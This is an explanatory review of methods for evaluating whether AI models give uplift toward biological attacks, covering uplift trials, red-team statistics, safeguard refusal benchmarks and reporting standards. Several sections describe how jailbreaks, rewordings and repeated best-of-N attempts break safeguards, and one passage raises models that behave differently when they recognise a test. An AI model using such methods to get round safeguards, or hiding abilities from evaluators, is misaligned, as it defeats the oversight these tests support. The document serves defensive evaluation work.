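*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) is an influential early comparison from RAND, a US research institute. It tested whether language models from the summer of 2023 helped people plan a large-scale biological attack. The researchers divided 12 main teams of three among four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two models. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours.

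Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored alone, then met for two days. For each plan, the expert with the lowest score spoke first, followed by the one with the highest, and everyone gave a final score after the discussion. The researchers combined the biology and security scores with a geometric mean, so a low score in either area lowered the result more than it would in an ordinary average. A plan with 9 for biology and 1 for security would get 3 rather than 5.

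Plans from teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, and plans from teams without one scored 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least this large would appear 64% of the time if the models made no difference. No plan reached the "satisfactory" range, which began at 7.

The RAND study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. Scores for the four internet-only teams ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, a spread six times as large as the average gap between teams with and without a model. RAND concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

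Results from three additional teams supported that conclusion. Two teams with little experience of biology or language models came last and third from last among the 15. The third, whose members were experienced with language models, had the highest score, 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues attribute its biology score to its reading of the scientific literature rather than its skill with the model. The experts also did not formally discuss that team's plan, and such discussion had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

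Safeguards also complicate the result, because one of the models refused many detailed questions and its users went back to searching the web. An attacker using a version without safeguards might have got more help. Walsh (2024) argued that RAND's study and another early one were better treated as guides for future research than as definitive findings. That seems right, because the study was good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 didn't transform attack planning, but it couldn't show that they gave no help.

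OpenAI had a similar result with GPT-4. In its test of 100 people, the model gave at most a mild improvement in accuracy over the internet alone, and the difference was not significant, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Each condition had only 25 people.

### Two frameworks from 2026

Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-teamers record a failure and move on as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could have used the text. Testers also rarely measure what people could achieve with a web search alone, and GAO's covert test had no such comparison group either. Stopping at the first harmful output can be reasonable in a safeguard test, because the question is whether the safeguards hold. The complaint is much stronger when a developer uses the same exercise to estimate how much harm its model could cause.

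Some researchers want every uplift study to have at least three conditions: people working without AI, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-only condition shows whether people add anything. If the AI does as well alone as it does with people, they may just be passing on its answers.

They also want larger studies, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. A study should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. The required size depends heavily on how many people succeed without the model. By a standard approximation, detecting a rise from 10% to 50% takes roughly 30 people in each group, while a rise from 2% to 10% takes roughly 230. A fivefold threshold also seems too high for the worst harms, since a trial designed around it could easily miss a doubling.

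If a study finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues want an equivalence test before anyone calls the model safe. Researchers running the test decide in advance how much uplift is tolerable, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If the limit for the radio repairers were 20 points, the trial with 80 people would fail because its interval reaches 25 points. The trial with 800 people would pass, even though its uplift was significant.

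Gupta and colleagues' framework, published in July 2026, divides an uplift study into three parts: who counts as a non-expert, which threats the study covers, and what result counts as "material" uplift. They tried it on a pre-release model with 527 participants across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Some participants planned without the model, some used it from the start, and some planned without it on the first day and used it to revise their plan on the second. This design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one.

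An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Yet experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones. An evaluator who looked only at the quality of the instruction would have been equally concerned about both domains.

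The rule for material uplift can produce false alarms and can also miss real uplift. No group revised its plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from having another day to think. If experts' estimate of a plan's chance of success rose from 2% to 9%, the increase would not count, even though the estimate had more than quadrupled, because it is less than a tenth of the 0–100% scale. The researchers also applied a strict correction for testing many measures at once, which Vaccaro and colleagues warn can hide real risks.

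After the radiological result, the developer trained the model on examples aimed at the problem and updated its content filter. In follow-up tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. A result measured against thresholds is more useful than a list of alarming answers, because the developer can check whether its changes worked. But the retest doesn't show what the model could do if someone got past the new protections.

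### Trials with novices

Plans and expert ratings don't show whether anyone could carry out the work. Researchers can't test that with real weapons, so they use harmless tasks that need some of the same skills.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey et al., 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with employees who had never done laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a much larger, eight-week trial for Active Site, a nonprofit, in the summer of 2025. Two other studies used only computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and coding tasks, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre,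 van Soest et al., 2026) describes a trial of security exercises at RAND for AISI.

| Trial | Participants | Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | One laboratory procedure, first attempt | 3 of 5 succeeded | 1 of 5 succeeded |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Three core laboratory tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology on a computer | About 17% accuracy | About 5% accuracy |
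| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | Whole cyber operations | Mostly no significant difference | Mostly no significant difference |

If the AI made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least as favourable to it as the Los Alamos result about a quarter of the time. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck. They say the pilot was too small for statistical conclusions, and argue that people vary too much for uplift studies to depend on significance tests at all. They would rather record exactly where each person succeeds or gets stuck. This conflicts with the demand for 95% power, although a large trial can meet that demand and also record each person's progress.

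Hong and colleagues ran a trial comparing people who had AI with people who did not. On their main measure, completing all three core tasks, the AI group did slightly worse, but the difference was well within chance. When they divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps are not independent, since someone who fails early also misses the later ones, but the pattern suggests that the models helped people get started and get further. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

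Few participants completed the core tasks, so the trial had less statistical power than planned. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The trial makes a very large uplift from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for the average novice, but it could have missed a smaller one.

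How the participants used the models may explain part of the result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what was going wrong. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing DNA sequences. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI came to see it as less useful, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

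The uplift was much larger on computer tasks, where novices' accuracy rose a little more than threefold with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' ratios of successes to failures. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although the models working alone often did better still. The AI group outscored the internet group on seven of the eight benchmarks. It did no better on the eighth, a long task for which the researchers gave both groups a key scientific paper. Finding the right source may therefore have been a large part of how AI helped on the other benchmarks, though refusals and a missing instruction also affected the eighth.

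Long sequences of tasks seem to be hard for novices even when every step takes place on a screen. Participants in the cyber trial needed no laboratory skill, yet AI helped them little with whole operations, so the difference between thinking and laboratory work may not fully explain where AI helps. The trial couldn't measure uplift well on the harder exercises, because nearly everyone failed them with or without AI. On the easiest exercise, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and five for people with technical backgrounds. Half of the participants with AI also ran into refusals, so the trial probably understates what a model without safeguards could do.

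### Whether beating experts is warning enough

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, current models outperform people with PhDs on written tests that involve answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. People disagree about how worrying this is.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. They think many safety assessments create a false sense of security by assuming that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. They cite a past attacker who managed difficult chemical work, and they report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding biological task.

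Their evidence is strong on what models can explain but much weaker on what people can then do, because nobody in the exercise tried to follow the guidance. When Active Site's novices tried laboratory work with newer models, 95% failed to complete the core tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the outcome. The median predicted success rate for the AI group was 27%, and virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off at 40%.

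But the same trial is also evidence against relying on hands-on skill as a barrier. Five people with almost no laboratory experience completed all three tasks in eight weeks with only the internet. An attacker could have more time, more motivation and better-trained accomplices than the average volunteer, and a few people could benefit greatly without the average showing it. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

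Besides skill, an attacker needs a laboratory, materials and the intent to cause harm. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and its volunteers had no intention of hurting anyone. Mouton and colleagues found 36 attacks with biological weapons, with a median death toll of zero, among roughly 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. That record suggests that few people try and those who do usually fail. It is less reassuring about future attacks, because one reason so few people try may be that the work is hard, and a capable model could make it easier.

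Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to weigh these considerations together and estimate the chance of a major human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3% before they saw the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. They thought the chance would be about 0.7% if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. They expected risk to rise with skill, but by much less, which makes sense if most people would still lack the materials or intent. These are only opinions about a rare event, and individual estimates varied enormously.

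The *International AI Safety Report* calls the relationship between benchmark scores and real-world performance "poorly understood". Benchmarks were most useful when models did badly on them. Low scores were then the easiest argument that a model was safe, because a model that knew less than the experts was unlikely to teach a novice much. In an essay published by METR (2026), a researcher on the Active Site trial points out that developers can no longer rely on this argument, because models now beat experts on most of the biology tests. A high score does not, however, establish that a model is dangerous.

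Trials are too slow to replace benchmarks. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it ran. The models in all of these trials date from 2025 or earlier, and virology scores have risen considerably since then. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest working out from past trials how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then using each new model's scores to estimate its uplift. That would need many comparable trials, but their table of public evaluations has only nine entries, four without a sample size. The METR essay proposes large trials about every six months, with benchmarks in between. It also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them, and to think in advance about which results should make them act.

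## What a clean result shows, and for how long

A clean result usually comes with a count, such as 300 tries and no failures. Even if the testers had good access and experts judged the answers properly, readers still have to determine what that count rules out. They can do this with standard statistics for tries like the ones the testers made. It is much harder to do for attackers, who choose their own methods, or for later versions of the product.

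### The rule of three

In a hypothetical safeguard test, testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and none succeeds. The safeguard's failure rate is the chance that any one attempt gets such help. If that rate were 1%, the chance of 300 attempts without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At any higher rate, a clean result would be even less likely. Statisticians therefore treat 1% as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts. Thirty clean attempts put the bound at about 10%, and 3,000 at about 0.1%.

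The bound is an upper limit on the true rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate could be zero or 0.9%, since 300 clean tries are consistent with both.

A 1% failure rate matters because attackers can try again. Someone who makes 100 independent tries, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that this person has at most a 5% chance, testers would need about 5,850 clean tries, or roughly 58 for every try the attacker can make. An automated testing tool could make that many tries, but a team of virologists couldn't. Account bans are useful because they limit the attacker's tries. If a company suspended each account after ten tries, the attacker's chance would be about 10% per account.

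The rule also depends on every try being judged correctly. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, warns that test software routinely records a try as unsuccessful when the scoring program couldn't evaluate it. This can happen when the connection fails, the provider blocks the reply, or the model gives hedged, partial help. If 60 of the 300 tries ended this way, only 240 count, and the bound rises to 1.25%.

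The problem is worse if real failures are harder to score than refusals, which is plausible for hedged answers. If a quarter of the dangerous answers couldn't be scored and the program recognised 80% of the rest, it would detect only 60% of all dangerous answers (0.75 × 0.8), and the bound would be 3 ÷ (300 × 0.6), or about 1.7%.

### When tries resemble each other

If ten people make 300 tries, those tries are not independent, because each tester has favourite tricks. If a tester's first ten tries fail, the next twenty may fail for the same reason. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 if one of a tester's tries gives no information about the others and 1 if all of a tester's tries turn out the same way.

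Survey researchers use a formula to convert correlated answers into an equivalent number of independent ones. If each tester makes *m* tries, the effective number is *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the total number of tries and ρ is the correlation between tries by the same tester. With ten testers, 30 tries each and a hypothetical correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 300 ÷ 6.8, or about 44, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 7%. If the correlation were 1, the 300 tries would count as only ten.

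The formula is only a rough guide when there are no failures. Another standard model, in which each tester has their own success rate, gives a bound of about 3% for the same correlation. Both figures are several times higher than the simple rule's.

A clean result can't be used to estimate ρ, because every try had the same outcome. Testers have to take a value from an earlier exercise that found failures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, shows how uneven success can be. In a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 of those people, about 26%, succeeded at least once.

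If everyone had succeeded at the average rate, a person who sent 100 messages would have had a 94% chance of at least one break, and participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average. Some participants probably sent very few, and some models were much easier to break than others, with rates from 0.3% to 11.4%. Differences in skill presumably also help explain why some people never succeeded. Five participants picked at random would have had a 22% chance of including nobody who succeeded, so a small team can get a clean result simply because of who is on it.

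### Attackers choose their tries

A bound on the failure rate calculated from sampled prompts applies to other prompts drawn the same way, but an attacker can concentrate on whatever the safeguards handle worst.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) shows how a low average failure rate can hide a gap on one theme. It tested 52 models on SecureBio's set of 542 biology prompts. Experts judged that models should refuse 398 of them for ordinary users and answer the other 144, which are harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on the hazardous prompts, at 96.4%. But one theme, which the researchers kept anonymous for safety, accounted for 42–45% of the hazardous prompts that the four best models answered. These models answered up to 83% of the prompts on that theme, and most of the 52 models answered all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average failure rate of 3.6% would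 badly mislead anyone worried about that theme. If the researchers had left the theme out, the average would have looked better and the test would have missed the gap.

The wording of a request can matter as much as its subject. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models they were testing. For one request to Phi-4, a small open-weight model, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Three hundred clean tries with the original wording would have correctly put the failure rate for that wording below 1%, but would not have revealed the much higher rate for the rewording.

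A clean result doesn't limit how often an untested attack method might succeed, however many attempts the test included. In SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the configurations with full public safeguards refused every request on a benchmark of hazardous biology tasks. Gray Swan attacked the same model with jailbreaks and reports a 2.9% chance that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons would succeed. At that rate, an attacker who made 24 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. The two results don't conflict, because the tests used different tasks and may have used different configurations. But the 100% refusal rate alone gave no way to predict the 2.9%.

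### Estimating what nobody has found

When two teams find weaknesses, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many they both missed. The estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *c*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of weaknesses each team found and *c* is the number on both lists. For example, if the teams found 20 and 15 weaknesses, with 6 on both lists, the estimated total is 50. The teams have found 29 between them, so about 21 remain unseen.

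This estimate is loose because it rests on only six shared findings. A standard correction for small numbers lowers the total to 47, with a 95% range from the 29 already found to about 67. Shared blind spots would make the estimate too low, but it is still useful for interpreting retests. If the developer repairs all 29 weaknesses and the same teams test again, the teams may well report a clean result while 21 others remain.

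A single team can use the Good–Turing method to estimate the chance that its next finding will be of a new kind. Testers sort their findings into kinds, then divide the number of kinds that turned up only once by the total number of findings. If 12 of 40 findings are the only one of their kind, the chance is about 12 ÷ 40, or 30%. When a team has found many kinds only once, it has probably missed others. If every kind has turned up several times, the team is mostly finding the same things again.

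In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this method from ecology to software testing. Ecologists who collect insects in a rainforest use the rare species in their sample to estimate how many species they missed. Böhme treated the behaviours of a computer program as species and the inputs from an automated testing tool as the sample. He tested the idea on six open-source programs, for a total of 8.2 months of running time, and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as testing continued.

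*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the same reasoning to tests that find no errors. An error would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance that the next input reveals an error can't be higher than the chance that it reveals something new. AI testers could sort a model's replies into kinds. If 1,000 replies included eight kinds that appeared only once, the chance that the next reply would be a new kind would be about 0.8%, and the chance that it would be dangerous would be no higher. The rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.3% for 1,000 tries with no dangerous reply, so the trend in new kinds is more useful than the 0.8% figure. If new kinds keep appearing, the testers have a good reason to continue.

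Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that no matter how long a tool runs without finding a flaw, nobody can report any confidence that none exists. He instead offers a more modest guarantee about what the same tool would find if it kept running. This guarantee is reasonable for an automated attacker that generates prompts by a fixed procedure. It is weaker for human testers, who change their methods as they learn, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who works in a completely different way.

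### Updating a belief

A 95% bound on how often a model might fail doesn't give the probability that the model has a dangerous ability at all. That probability depends partly on what the reader had reason to believe before the test.

In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 30 have a dangerous ability. A test that detects the ability in 60% of the models that have it (its catch rate) finds it in 18 and misses it in 12. If the test never raises a false alarm, the other 70 models also get clean results, so 12 of the 82 models with clean results, or about 15%, have the ability. With a catch rate of 90%, the test would miss only three, or about 4% of the 73 models with clean results. The table gives the chance that a model has the ability after a clean result for other starting beliefs. All the figures are invented.

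| Belief before the test | Catch rate 30% | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 23% | 15% | 4% |
| 95% | 93% | 88% | 66% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to safeguard tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested over two years, so 95% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a new system can be bypassed. If a test that catches 90% of bypassable systems found no bypass, that chance would still be about two in three.

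A second clean result helps only if the second test could catch what the first one missed. If a model had a 30% chance of having the ability before testing, clean results from two independent tests, each with a 60% catch rate, would lower that chance to 6%. If the second test had exactly the same blind spots as the first, the chance would stay at 15%, where the first clean result left it.

All of this depends on the catch rate, which model reports almost never give. The most direct way to measure it is to plant known weaknesses and count how many the testers find, but a small number of them leaves a wide range. If a team finds 12 of 20, its catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. A reader who put the chance of a weakness at 30% before the test would then put it somewhere between 8% and 22% after a clean result. For capability tests, a developer could train a copy of the model to conceal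 its knowledge of a harmless subject and see whether the testers uncover it.

Testing organisations could also review their past clean results and count how many later proved wrong. This would take little effort, but it would make the tests look more reliable than they were, because many weaknesses never become known and a criminal who finds one has no reason to report it.

Neither method works well on a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. If the planted weakness is a switched-off filter, it stays off whether or not the model suspects a test, so a team could find every such weakness and still miss an ability the model shows only in ordinary use. Poor elicitation also lowers the catch rate.

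Readers who don't know the catch rate can try several values. If they would approve the release whether the rate was 40% or 90%, they don't need a precise figure. If their answer changes within that range, they can't decide from the clean result alone, and the developer should find out more about how good the test was.

### Forecasting rare failures

A popular model answers far more requests in a day than any test can include, so some researchers try to predict rare failures from small tests. They start by estimating the probability that the model will answer each request, rather than recording a yes or no. A model that refuses a request ten times in a row might still answer it once in 10,000 attempts.

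Angell and colleagues asked five small open-weight models the same 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) also found that sampling more answers reveals more jailbreaks, but with diminishing returns. It concludes that a moderate number of samples is often enough to reveal most of the harmful behaviour that people would observe in practice. That may be enough for everyday harms. For help with a weapon, failures that appear only after thousands of tries also matter, because a patient attacker needs only one.

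Measuring a rare failure rate by brute force takes many samples. To reduce the number, Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers much more often, then divide each harmful answer's contribution to the estimate by how much likelier the copy was than the original to produce it. In an invented example, 100 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and each was 2,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original. The original's estimated failure rate is then 20% ÷ 2,000, or one in 10,000. Testers sampling the original would need an average of 10,000 tries to see one such failure. In the experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. However, it requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single requests to small models that don't reason before answering. They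 also relied on AI judges to decide which answers were harmful.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict from a small sample of requests how dangerous the worst request in a large set would be. They measured how likely each sampled request was to produce a harmful answer, took the ten highest probabilities, and extended the trend. They found that the negative logarithm of *Q*, the highest probability expected among *n* requests, tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. For example, if *Q* is 1 in 10,000 among 100 requests and 1 in 1,000 among 1,000, its negative natural logarithm falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If the trend continues, *Q* will be about 1 in 180 among 10,000 requests and 1 in 50 among 100,000.

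The researchers tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. That is impressive for an extrapolation to 100 times as many requests, but when the forecast is one in 1,000, the true rate could easily be one in 100. Across their experiments on the worst request, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which would give a developer false confidence.

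To save money, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment with actual answers, the forecasts were right three times out of four about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. The largest extrapolation covered a thousandfold increase in requests, and the increase in real use can be far larger.

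Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied an attacker who repeats each request up to 1,000 times. A simple forecast uses the success rate in the first 100 tries, so it predicts that a request with no successes will never succeed. By the rule of three, that request's true success rate could be as high as 3%. The researchers instead assume that each request has its own hidden success rate and estimate how those rates are distributed. This also works well for tries that are correlated because they repeat the same request.

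If the attacker has broken a share *S* of the requests after *n* tries each, the share still unbroken after *N* tries is about (1 − *S*) × (*n* ÷ *N*)^α. The exponent α describes how quickly further tries break the remaining requests, and the researchers estimate it from the first *n* tries. With invented values of *S* = 60%, *n* = 100, *N* = 1,000 and α = 0.3, about 20% of the requests would remain unbroken. In tests with 159 harmful requests, this forecast was wrong by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simple forecast. Ranking attacks by a single try can also be misleading. In the experiments, one attack did worse than a rival on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

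These forecasts all apply only to conditions like those tested. Feng and colleagues say that their fitted values describe one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, and that changing the requests could change every prediction. Jones and colleagues assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt. A forecast can therefore show that 900 clean tries don't make a failure in 90,000 unlikely, but it can't account for a jailbreak invented after the test.

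### How a result goes out of date

Developers can change a product's safeguards without giving it a new name. To find out how much this affects refusals, Marshall and colleagues gave BioTIER to four leading models in the spring of 2026 and again on 2 July, with the same prompts and grading. Three of the four had changed by 12 points or more on the hazardous prompts. SecureBio then began to repeat the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes the results from October and early November.

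| Model | Dates in 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to 2 July | 45.5% to 73.5% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| GPT-5.5 | May to 2 July | 67.2% to 52.3% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| Grok 4.20 | May to 2 July | 80.2% to 68.0% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to 2 July | 94.9% to 95.0% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
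| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% to about 80% | Rose slightly |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | Stayed near 99% | 37.3% to 56.7% |

Chance is unlikely to explain changes this large on identical prompts. Grok 4.7's 8.5-point fall means it answered about 34 more of the 398 hazardous prompts. SecureBio attributes the two autumn changes to blocks by the companies' surrounding systems rather than by the models themselves. That fits Anthropic's statement that it had been reducing false alarms from its classifiers. Most other models on the dashboard stayed steady, so a month-old result isn't necessarily wrong, but readers couldn't have known which results were out of date unless someone had rerun the test.

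The changes went in both directions. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused many more hazardous prompts in July than in May, while still answering almost as many harmless ones. So an alarming result can also go out of date, which supports the AI companies' complaint that GAO's covert test applied to earlier versions of their products. Claude Opus 5.5 became far more useful to biologists within a week, but its refusal score alone would not show this, because it still refused almost every hazardous prompt.

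Each BioTIER prompt is a single request in English, with no jailbreak or follow-up questions. The score records only whether the model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct or dangerous. Some of the hazardous prompts cover research that Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should be able to discuss, so a lower refusal score doesn't always reflect equally serious mistakes. Developers can use the prompts before releasing a model, so SecureBio withholds some to check whether a model has been trained on the rest.

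A capability result can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because people build better scaffolding, connect the model to new tools and learn how to get more out of it. This is especially important for open-weight models, because the developer can no longer withdraw them and anyone can keep improving the tools used with them. If such a model failed a test in March with the best tools then available, that result is weak evidence of what it could do with the tools available in November.

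New attack methods can make a safeguard result out of date even if the product hasn't changed. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has run 19 public contests in which people invent new attacks, and it uses those attacks in its own tests. By early December 2026 its tracker had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, with results for 54 models on the tests of chemical and biological safeguards. Each chart has a measurement date, which matters when comparing models because a model that did well against last year's attacks may not have been tested against this year's.

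GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge. It also recommends separate results for each major way the model is offered, because different customers may get different protections. A developer that follows this advice could decide in advance what would trigger a new test, such as a new model version, a change to a classifier, an added tool or a published jailbreak. It could also set a deadline for retesting in case it misses one of these triggers.

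Repeating every test each week would be impractical because some require a team of virologists. A developer could run an inexpensive automated test like BioTIER often and call in the specialists when the score changes. But a new jailbreak may not affect the score on a fixed set of plain requests, so the developer also has to watch for attacks that people discover elsewhere.

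## Reporting results without publishing hazards

Readers can tell what a clean result rules out only if they know how many attempts the testers made, which configuration they tested, and how they judged the answers. Testers usually record all of this, but model reports omit much of it. Some of it should be left out, because a complete account of a successful test could show an attacker what to do.

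### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, with 28 criteria in six categories. The researchers revised the standard after comments from experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies.

| Category | Criteria | What readers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and ability in question, the scores that would count for or against the ability, and an example question with an answer |
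| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how reliable the grading was |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
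| Baseline | 5 | How well people did on the test, who they were and what help they had, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The developer's conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time allowed for discussion, and any disagreements |

A developer gets half a mark for giving the minimum information on a criterion and a full mark for giving most of the rest. On the model version criterion, the minimum is stating whether it tested the released version and which safeguards were on. If it tested only an earlier version, a full mark also requires an estimate of how much the two versions differ in ability.

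The margin of error is easy to provide and helps readers a great deal. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, it could plausibly score from 74% to 89%. Another model that scores 87% may therefore be no better.

The interpretation category covers the developer's decision as well as the test. Developers should state how long their safety staff had to consider the results before release, whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant, and which results would have led to a higher risk rating. For a full mark, they must also state whether they registered those criteria in advance, publicly or with a credible outside body.

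STREAM measures how well a developer describes its tests, not how good the tests are. A developer could get full marks for fully describing a poor test, but readers could then see that the test was poor. McCaslin and colleagues think a report must satisfy every criterion before outsiders can scrutinise it properly. That seems too strict, because a missing forecast hinders scrutiny much less than a missing model version does. Since the criteria differ this much in importance, readers learn more from which ones a report fails than from its total score.

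### Three model reports from 2025

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders, and the comparison uses 23 in all. Eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the remaining seven were met by none.

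These figures combine the best parts of all three reports, so they make each one look better than it is. One test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and another met only 8 of 22. No test in the Claude 4 report met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19. All three companies used a version of the same virology test, and each could have improved its report by including details that another gave. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite.

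The seven unmet criteria include some of the most important. No report gave an example question from its benchmarks. Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers can't tell from that whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. No report fully described its elicitation either.

None of the companies stated clearly what results would have proved its conclusion wrong. Anthropic came fairly close by publishing thresholds for individual tests, but it didn't explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower rating. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole. They suggest publishing an indicative list of worrying results in advance, which a developer could revise later if it explained why.

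The companies published their reports before STREAM came out, so they weren't ignoring it. Reed and colleagues chose these three reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so the average report at the time was probably worse. All three researchers also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently, but they invited each company's safety team to object before the scoring was finished.

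### Signs of improvement in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a similar scoring of 2026 model reports, so it is hard to tell how much reporting has improved overall. Some individual reports are good on points that STREAM covers. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra gave thresholds for its practical biology tests, scores with refusals counted both ways, and results from a version without refusals. These details let readers see how far each score was from its threshold and how much refusals affected the scores.

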